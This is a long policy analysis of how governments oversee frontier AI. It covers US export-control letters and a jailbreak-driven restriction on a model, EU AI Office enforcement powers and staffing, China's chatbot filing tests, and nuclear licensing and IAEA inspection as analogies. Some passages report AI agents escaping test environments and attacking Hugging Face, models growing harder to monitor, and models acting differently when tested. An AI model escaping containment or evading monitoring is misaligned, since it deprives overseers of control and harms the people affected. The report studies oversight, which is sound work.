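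Those people already have a heavy workload. BIS processed 30,500 license applications in 2025, or about 120 every working day, for everything from chips to machine tools. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that this was 20% below the bureau's average for 2019 to 2023, and that the average wait had risen from 38 days in 2023 to 62. She also cited reports that BIS was holding some applications indefinitely, although the rules require it to resolve them or refer them to the President within 90 days. Warren is the committee's senior Democrat and a critic of the administration, but most of her figures come from the bureau's annual reports.

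Chip companies seem to have waited even longer. Their licenses for sales to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry figures in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The size of the backlog is harder to establish, but Warren asked BIS how many applications it had received and how many it had processed, which would give a rough idea.

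The requested money would do little to fix these problems. Kessler asked for 370 more enforcement positions but only 38 more for engineers and technical experts, who would mainly support enforcement. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* found nothing in the request about reducing the license backlog. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last done bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016.

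A bureau like BIS can stop a model with one letter, but licensing new models as they come out would be much harder. Licensing would require people who can read a developer's test results and decide within weeks whether the safeguards are good enough. Kessler's answer about CAISI suggests that BIS relies on others for this work.

### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, around the end of Trump's 60-day deadline, and the administration declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers and who may read it.

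Conner also asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to the United Kingdom, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. If British testers had to wait for the Americans to finish, they could have little or no time before a release. Two teams testing at once are also more likely to find a flaw than one.

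Before the framework existed, OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. On June 26, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

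Influence over early access is valuable even if every model eventually reaches the public. A bank that gets a new model a month before its competitors can repair its software first, and a company that sells security software can improve its product. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, imagined officials giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. He offered no evidence that this has happened, but a secret list would make it hard to find out.

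### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, set up internal teams to check that the controls work, and accept outside audits and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Accord is one page long and voluntary, so it would not legally prevent a company from continuing to sell a model after an auditor found serious problems.

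On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The Force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others.

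The announcement neither explained what authority the Force would have nor gave it a role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Clayton said the group would examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. The Force's first scheduled product is a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due within 120 days, or around February 1, 2027.

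The administration thus can't enforce its list of safeguards, and its export power isn't tied to any such list. Clayton's group could recommend a statute that connects the safeguards to the export power, though Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation.

### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. The administration can reply that the framework is voluntary and cite section 3(c) of Trump's order.

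The critics are right about Anthropic's situation in June. For 18 days, the company could not legally let a foreigner use Fable without the government's permission. Since it couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, in practice it needed a license to offer the model to anyone.

OpenAI's case is less clear. As far as the public record shows, it received a request and could have refused without breaking any law, but it knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks before. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, warned at the July hearing that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer ignores the path in Trump's order, according to S&P Global. That warning gives developers good reason to cooperate.

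This arrangement still isn't a general licensing system, because no known rule requires every developer to apply for a license. A court might also hold that Commerce can't control remote access at all, so a developer willing to lose several weeks of sales and fight in court might win. Outsiders can't tell how many is-informed letters Commerce has sent to AI companies, because the letters are private. The system therefore depends on what developers expect the government to do, and a future administration could drop it or make it much stricter without changing a published rule.

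### No criteria, record or appeal

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on June 18. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, whether he had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what would persuade him to lift the requirement (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Three of the four, Obernolte, Franklin and Lieu, sponsored the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

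Without published criteria, other developers could not know which jailbreaks would bring a similar letter. Anthropic believes no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and it warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt essentially all new releases. It has started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Commerce could have published even a rough scale like this before June, so that companies would at least have known what to test for.

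Without the technical record, outsiders can't judge whether Lutnick overreacted. Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, but Commerce could publish how severe a flaw is and the tests behind that judgment without publishing the method. The secrecy also encouraged people to suspect a grudge, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic over the company's ban from the Pentagon. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

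Export law makes it difficult for a court to review the evidence behind the order. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution, but it probably can't win by showing that the department's evidence was weak, which was Anthropic's main objection.

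Anthropic complied and negotiated instead. This ended the shutdown fairly quickly and produced a stronger filter, which favors the government's approach. The Center for American Progress also accepted that the order might have been legitimate. But a company losing customers every day, with no practical way to appeal, will promise a lot to get its product back. Anthropic's commitments on early access, staff and computing power may all be good policy. If they are, Congress should require them of every developer with a comparable model.

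## The European AI Office and China's Cyberspace Administration

The European Union and China already impose legal duties on AI developers and have officials to enforce them. The EU lets a company release a model without permission but holds it accountable for that model, while China requires a company to pass a government review before it opens a chatbot to the public.

### What Europe asks of a developer

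The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market, wherever their developers trained them. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider must document certain information for authorities or for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training content.

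The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do large-scale harm. This threshold is a tenth of the figure in most American bills. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example would reach it in under four days at full speed.

The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The notice may arrive before training ends, but the Commission can't respond by forbidding the run, so this is registration, not a license. The provider can argue that its model is less dangerous than the compute suggests, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also put a sufficiently capable model in the same category even if it is below the threshold. That partly solves the problem of training becoming more efficient, which the two Senate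 bills left to Congress.

Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by attacking them. They must also reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

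The Act gives little detail about how much testing is enough. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills this in with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to prove that it does.

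Suppose the imaginary developer Birch signs the code and wants to sell a new model in Europe. It would write a safety framework, normally have independent evaluators test the model, and send the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. It could release the model the day it sent the report, without waiting for the office to read it. If the model was later involved in a serious cyberattack, Birch would have five days to send a first report, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act.

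Cedar would probably escape these duties because it never puts its model on the market. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027, to comply (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

### The powers in force since August 2

For the first year of these duties, the AI Office could engage with developers only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to:

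- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model, with its own staff or independent experts, and demand access for that purpose, including to source code;
- order a provider to comply with the Act or to reduce a systemic risk;
- restrict a model on the European market, withdraw it or recall it.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, publicly raised the possibility of recalling AI models on September 11, after a journalist asked about OpenAI's runaway agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. A recall would have little effect on a model whose weights the developer had already published.

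The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Birch earned $7 billion last year, its maximum fine would be $210 million. For Alder, the smaller developer that earned $300 million over three years, 3% of a year's turnover would be only about $3 million, so the €15 million maximum would apply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) described these powers as the end of a grace period. A provider that blocks an evaluation can be fined even if its model is safe.

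A company can challenge these decisions at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. This gives the company a clearer route of appeal than Anthropic had in June.

### From questions to a possible investigation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

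The Office sent one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor joined its informal compliance talks.

It is unclear how binding the requests were. Each was titled "Simple request for information", a phrase that in EU competition law means the recipient may decline to answer but can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq describes the same rule for simple requests about certain AI systems, but it says that requests for information in general are legally binding. The Act allows fines for providers of general-purpose models that fail to comply with a request, so ignoring one would be risky.

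Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the recipients did answer the safety questions. On November 6, the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

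That remark shows the limits of incident reporting more clearly than the American debates about deadlines do. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, whether the deadline is five days or 72 hours. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the Commission on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, though it may wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The AI Office has not yet fined any provider of a general-purpose model or ordered such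 a model off the market.

The companies will have a good argument if the proceedings go ahead, because the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarized a New York Times article that called the breach a murky area for enforcement. The Commission's best reply is probably Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling it. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the breaches as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

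That reply is stronger if the model was already on sale in some form, because its provider was then plainly subject to Article 55, and weaker if nobody outside the company had used it. If the Commission loses on this point, it will have little power over the period in which the worst known incidents have occurred.

### The people in Brussels

The AI Office has 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares in July. Most of them don't supervise developers, since the Office also promotes European AI research and industry. The two teams that do most of the enforcement have 72 people, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety.

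Smaller figures have circulated widely. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 for the evaluation unit. Both figures seem to cover roughly the safety team alone. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that this team had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The team has therefore probably had between 35 and 45 members throughout 2026.

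The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement. Soares explained that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, an Associated Press report (McNeil, 2026), gave the impression that the new staff were about to start work. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 openings during 2027, presumably much the same posts, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel them.

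The AI Office's employment terms are unattractive for an engineer with other offers. New recruits get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years. Applicants must be EU citizens, speak two EU languages and pass the EU's entrance tests. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's 2025 job postings. EU staff pay little tax, but technical workers at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year.

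Transformer also reported that hiring took several months, that some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime, and that officials felt pressure to recruit from all 27 member states. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the post of head of AI safety was vacant from the Office's creation in June 2024 until Delescluse took it in December 2025. The Office filled another gap by naming Alessandro Abate of Oxford as lead scientific adviser. It can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* noted, but their occasional advice cannot replace engineers who run tests every week.

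The Center for Future Generations, a think tank, estimated the Office's funding at €46.5 million, according to Transformer. Britain's AI Security Institute began with £100 million and had about 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The institute has no law to enforce, and it can hire people of almost any nationality and pay above normal civil service rates. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

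Outsiders who have proposed a figure want a much bigger staff:

- Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted over 200 people working on the AI rules when the Office had about 85 in all.
- Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* put the number needed to oversee the most powerful models at over 150.
- Eight think tanks asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

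As far as the reports show, none of these comes with a published calculation of the work involved, so they are better evidence of dissatisfaction than of the right number. But the safety team is small. If its 38 people supervised ten developers, there would be fewer than four for each, including managers, to read the reports, run tests and investigate incidents. In an open letter that Uuk summarized in November, three organizations wrote that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

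The Office's workload is also growing. On December 2, the Office began to share enforcement of a new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Touzet wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against devoting all its resources to cybersecurity and loss of control because those risks make headlines. Doubling the staff would make it easier for the Office to follow both recommendations.

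More staff would not remove the political difficulty. President Trump has accused the EU of "robbing" American companies with its fines, and the two developers facing a possible investigation are both American. Officials may hesitate to use a power that could start a trade dispute.

### China's review before launch

China regulates chatbots mainly through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is also an office of the Communist Party and has long supervised online content. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to complete a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes almost any chatbot for the general public.

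The Chinese word for this procedure, *bei'an*, usually means putting something on record. In most fields a company files its papers and continues operating, but for a public chatbot, officials test the service and can withhold the filing number. The procedure therefore works as a license by the definitions used here. Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies, demonstrated its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on August 31, after receiving approval.

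A company goes through these steps:

1. It assesses the service itself or hires an outside firm to do so, and writes a report.
2. It applies to the cyberspace office of its province, with the report, the rules its workers followed when labeling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the papers and question the model through test accounts. They can send the application back for changes.
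4. The central office in Beijing reviews the case and may test the model again.
5. If Beijing is satisfied, the service gets a filing number, which it has to display, and its name goes on a public list.

The Interim Measures set no deadline for this review. Employees of Chinese AI companies told the Financial Times in 2024 that officials had put questions to their models in batches. One said his company failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked other companies what to change, and passed on its second attempt, in a process that took months. CAIP's bill would have given American applicants a 60-day limit and an appeal board.

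Companies that build an app on an already approved model follow a lighter procedure. They register with the provincial office and don't need a full review in Beijing. A small firm that adds a chatbot to its shopping app can therefore save months by using another company's approved model, which presumably strengthens the companies that have one.

The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 611 on November 1, 2025, along with about 300 apps under the lighter procedure. If that rate held, the number of filed services would reach about 1,000 by December 2026.

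### The questions a Chinese chatbot must answer, and refuse

TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, turned the law's general language into tests with pass marks. A national standard with broadly the same tests replaced it in November 2025. Neither is formally a law, but a company that ignored them would have little chance of getting a filing number.

| Test in TC260-003 | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
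|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all listed risks | 1,000 questions, from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

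The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, and it must keep all these lists up to date.

The test of harmless questions stops a company from passing the refusal test by programming its chatbot to refuse everything about Chinese politics, history or religion. Its questions, drawn from the second bank, cover China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, among other subjects. The model must refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of 300 permitted ones. To pass both tests, it has to distinguish a question about how the legislature works from one that challenges the Party's right to rule.

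The document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first is violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, harming the country's image or promoting terrorism. The others are discrimination, unlawful business practices, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice. Some of these risks would concern any regulator, but the document gives the most attention to the first group and sets it the largest quota of blocked keywords per risk.

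The refusal test covers only the political and discrimination groups. TC260-003 tells companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malicious software or help make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test questions or pass marks for those dangers. A model could therefore pass every numerical test and still help a skilled user attack a power grid.

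The filing also does not cover training compute, theft of weights or the use of a model inside a company. The Interim Measures exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China. If Birch's escaped research model had been Chinese, the CAC would not have reviewed it under this procedure.

After a service launches, the CAC relies on app stores, complaints and enforcement campaigns. In a campaign that began in April 2025, it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that offered services without completing the required procedures. It can order a company to correct or suspend a service.

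### The two systems compared

| | European AI Office | Cyberspace Administration of China |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A general-purpose model on the market; extra duties above 10^25 operations | A public service that could influence opinion |
| Can the state refuse a launch? | Not in advance; it can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, by withholding the filing number |
| Main concern | Large-scale harm, copyright and transparency | Political and other forbidden content |
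| Purely internal use | Largely exempt; disputed for systemic-risk models | Exempt |
| Work for the company | Tests, risk assessments, a report and incident reports | Data checks, question banks, keyword lists and a self-assessment |
| Staff | 145, including 38 in AI safety | Not public |

The European system is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to licensing. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* noted that companies in the EU don't have to submit models for government review before launch. Slow officials can therefore delay a launch in China but not in Europe.

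Both governments leave most of the testing to companies. A Chinese developer has to write thousands of questions and have people check the answers, while a European one has to design experiments that could reveal a dangerous ability. The Chinese tests are more tedious but much easier to specify, because the authorities already know which answers they want. The European tests are harder to specify because nobody has a set list of questions that would show, for example, whether a model will escape its developer's control.

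The two regulators therefore also need different staff. A provincial official in China with some training can put prepared questions to a chatbot and judge whether it refused. The European AI Office needs people who can tell whether a model failed a hacking test because it lacked the ability or because the company tested it badly. Few people can do this, and the companies the Office supervises want to hire them too.

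The Chinese government doesn't publish how many people review generative AI filings, in Beijing or in the provinces, or the budget for their work. In 2025, services passed review at a rate of about 370 a year. If each took three weeks of staff time, the reviews would occupy about 25 full-time staff, plus more for failed or repeated applications. But nobody outside the CAC knows whether three weeks is realistic, so American lawmakers can't use China's experience to estimate what a licensing agency would cost. It does show that a state can review hundreds of AI services a year before launch if it tests them for things that are easy to check.

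## The nuclear comparison: reactor licenses and international inspection

Advocates of AI licensing often point to nuclear power, where a company needs the government's permission before it builds or runs a reactor. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grants that permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The NRC is a possible model for a domestic AI regulator, and the IAEA for a treaty that limits AI development everywhere.

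### How a reactor gets its license

A company that wants to build a new kind of reactor goes through these steps:

1. It describes its design to the NRC's staff, who tell it which parts will be hard to approve. These talks can start years before the application.
2. It applies, with a safety analysis that covers what could go wrong, from a broken pipe to an earthquake. The company uses calculations and experiments to show that the fuel would stay cool and the radiation would stay inside.
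3. NRC specialists check the analysis, ask questions and repeat some of the calculations. They write a safety evaluation, and a committee of outside experts gives its own opinion.
4. People who live near the site can contest the application before a panel of administrative judges.
5. The commission grants or refuses the license, which lasts up to 40 years and can be renewed.

A company that wants to build and run a nuclear reactor can apply for a construction permit first and an operating license later, or for one license that covers both. The Center for AI Policy proposed something close to the two-step route for AI, with one permit before training and another before release.

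The NRC also keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They work there every day, watch maintenance, read the logs and can go almost anywhere without notice. After several years the NRC moves them to another plant, so they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect.

The NRC asked Congress for $971.5 million and 2,792 full-time posts for fiscal year 2026, and planned to recover $819.4 million, about 84% of the money, from fees, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification*. The law requires the agency to recover nearly all of its budget except for certain excluded activities, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026). Only $189.4 million was to come from charges for particular pieces of work, such as reviewing an application, while annual fees on existing license holders would bring in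 $630.3 million. A new AI regulator would have no license holders at first, so it would need appropriations to get started.

### Nearly fifteen years for one design

NuScale, an American company, designed a small reactor that cools itself in an emergency without pumps or outside electricity. In January 2023 the NRC certified the design, the seventh it had cleared, according to Fortune (2023).

| Stage | Dates | Length |
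|---|---|---|
| Talks before the application | April 2008 to December 2016 | 8 years 8 months |
| Check that the application was complete | January to March 2017 | 3 months |
| Safety review | March 2017 to August 2020 | 41 months |
| Rulemaking to certify the design | August 2020 to January 2023 | 29 months |

NuScale said it spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labor preparing the information for its application, according to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*. At 1,800 hours per person a year, that labor equals about 1,100 people working for a year. The application ran to 12,000 pages, with 2 million more pages of supporting material. A quotation in *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators*, on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, put the NRC's work before the application at 43,000 staff hours, for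 which NuScale paid over $11 million. The formal review added to the NRC's charges, but most of NuScale's money clearly went to engineering and evidence, not the regulator's time.

Both sides made the review longer than necessary. NuScale applied before it had finished the design, according to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022). It was still testing an important valve in the emergency cooling system, and the tests led to changes that NRC staff then had to review. The NRC proposed that NuScale answer questions within 30 days. NuScale asked for 60 and missed that deadline about 30% of the time.

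The NRC divided the work among many branches, whose reviewers didn't always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole reactor. It met its 42-month schedule but didn't notice early enough that it was exceeding its internal estimates of staff time.

The review dealt with serious problems. In one accident scenario, the emergency cooling system could have redistributed the boron that helps control the reactor, and the chain reaction might have restarted. NuScale changed the design partly because of this problem.

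A buyer would still need a license for a particular site before building the certified reactor. By the time the design was certified, NuScale had also raised its cost targets, according to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*. In November 2023, a group of utilities in Utah canceled what would have been the first plant, after its expected price of electricity had risen by about half.

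### Deadlines from Congress and the President

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up reactor licensing. The Act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that it would regulate efficiently and not limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. It also lowered the hourly fees for companies with advanced designs and set a 25-month limit for some applications that reuse an approved design at an existing nuclear site. In May 2025 President Trump went further with an executive order that gave the NRC 18 months to decide on any application for a new reactor, and until November 2026 to finish revising its rules.

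Reviews have become faster. On May 29, 2025, the NRC approved a more powerful version of NuScale's reactor, 22 months after accepting the application. Trump had issued his order only six days earlier, so it doesn't explain the speed of that review, and the staff already knew the basic design. In December 2025, the staff finished the safety review for the construction permit for TerraPower's Wyoming reactor after about 18 months, well ahead of the original schedule. TerraPower still needed a separate license to operate the reactor.

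The agency is also getting smaller. For 2027, NRC (2026) requested $892.3 million and 2,606 posts, a cut of 196 posts according to FedScoop. American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less* reports that the NRC attributes part of the reduction in its reactor safety budget to efficiencies from the ADVANCE Act. Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026) reported that some members of Congress wondered at hearings in the spring whether a smaller NRC could keep its standards. It is too early to tell, because an agency can meet a deadline by working better or by checking less, and outsiders can't tell which it has done until something breaks.

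### Whether licensing stifled nuclear power

Opponents of AI licensing often say that regulators killed nuclear power in the United States, and there is some evidence for this. In the 1970s, regulators changed safety requirements while plants were under construction, and builders had to redo finished work. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission report found that most of the agency's reviews of new reactors since the 1990s had run past their schedules or used a lot of staff time.

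But the biggest recent overrun came after the reactors were licensed. The NRC licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012. They entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. The builders had started before the detailed design was complete, few American workers had ever built a reactor, and Westinghouse, which had designed the reactors and was running the construction, went bankrupt in 2017. Utilities had also canceled dozens of planned reactors in the 1970s as demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected, many of them before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to much stricter regulation.

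These causes are hard to separate. For example, the NRC's quality rules make a badly poured wall more expensive to fix, so part of the cost of a construction mistake is regulatory. Licensing probably made reactors significantly more expensive, but it doesn't explain why Vogtle went so badly or why NuScale's first customers left.

AI developers have a better argument about time, which is that an AI regulator working at the NRC's pace would in effect ban new models. A reactor can run for 60 years, so its owner can tolerate a review of three and a half years. But if the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, then by the end of a 42-month review a competitor could train an equally good model with less than 3% of the compute. Even under Trump's 18-month limit, the competitor would need only about a fifth.

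### What an AI regulator could borrow

The NRC oversees fewer than 100 operating power reactors, all at fixed sites. A developer can copy a model onto thousands of machines in an afternoon and may change it the next month. Engineers also understand reactors well enough to calculate how hot the fuel would get if a pipe broke, and they can check the result using a mock-up with electric heaters. Nobody can similarly calculate whether a model will deceive its developer.

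An AI regulator can test for failures more easily than a nuclear regulator, because it can make a thousand copies of a model and attack every one, whereas deliberately melting down reactors is not a practical test. But a model may behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested.

Some of the NRC's methods would still work for AI. A reactor operator can make minor changes to its plant without the NRC's approval, as long as it first assesses the effect on safety and keeps a record. If a change would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident, the operator has to apply for a license amendment. Developers update their models so often that an AI license would need a similar rule. Deciding which changes count as minor would be hard, because a short round of extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

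The NRC also approves methods separately from reactors. NuScale submitted 14 reports on particular methods and features, some of them before its main application, and the staff could approve each one for later use. An AI developer could similarly get its protection against theft approved once and use it for several models. Reviewers could then spend more of each review on what was new.

Resident inspectors are probably the most useful idea to copy. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An on-site evaluator is much more likely than a yearly auditor to see what happens between releases. If one had been at Birch when its research model escaped, the government might have learned of the escape within the hour.

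The NRC employs its resident inspectors, pays them and decides when they move, and a plant can't legally turn them away. Embedded AI evaluators, by contrast, depend on a voluntary pledge that a company can withdraw, perhaps when their presence would be most inconvenient. Congress could fix this by giving evaluators a right of access, paying them through the government and requiring them to report serious dangers. Two inspectors at each of ten developers would be only 20 people, fewer than the European AI Office already has in its safety team. They would also need specialists to consult, just as a resident inspector who finds a strange crack can call a metals expert at headquarters.

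### How the IAEA checks a country's declaration

A government that accepts IAEA inspections declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with the operator's records, count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and send samples to a laboratory. They also seal containers and install cameras, so that on the next visit they can check the seals and recordings instead of measuring everything again. The agency tries to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb.

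The IAEA does this with roughly 300 inspectors and a regular budget for this work of around €150 million a year. It can manage with these resources because equipment does much of the monitoring. The agency monitors over 700 declared facilities with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to figures collected in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

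Counting declared material doesn't reveal what a government has left out. Iraq ran a secret weapons program alongside its declared facilities until the Gulf War of 1991. Many governments have since agreed to let inspectors visit undeclared places and take swabs, which can pick up tiny traces of uranium. Even with this access, the IAEA can't close a facility. It reports violations to its board, which can refer them to the UN Security Council. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

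### Treating compute like plutonium

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and cited UN Secretary-General António Guterres's support for an international AI body like the IAEA.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the much more detailed draft of 2025. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley that spent most of its history on technical research and turned toward policy in 2023, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). Scher's group thinks artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at everything, could kill everyone, and that nobody knows how to make it safe. So they want governments to stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades.

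The United States and China would lead the agreement. Their draft sets these limits on training:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone can train a model without asking.
- From 10^22 to 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. For further training of models that already exist, the limit is 10^23.

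The ban starts at a hundredth of the threshold set in most American bills. The imaginary company with 30,000 chips would reach it in less than 19 hours with its chips running at half speed. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 existing models above the limit in mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not build better ones.

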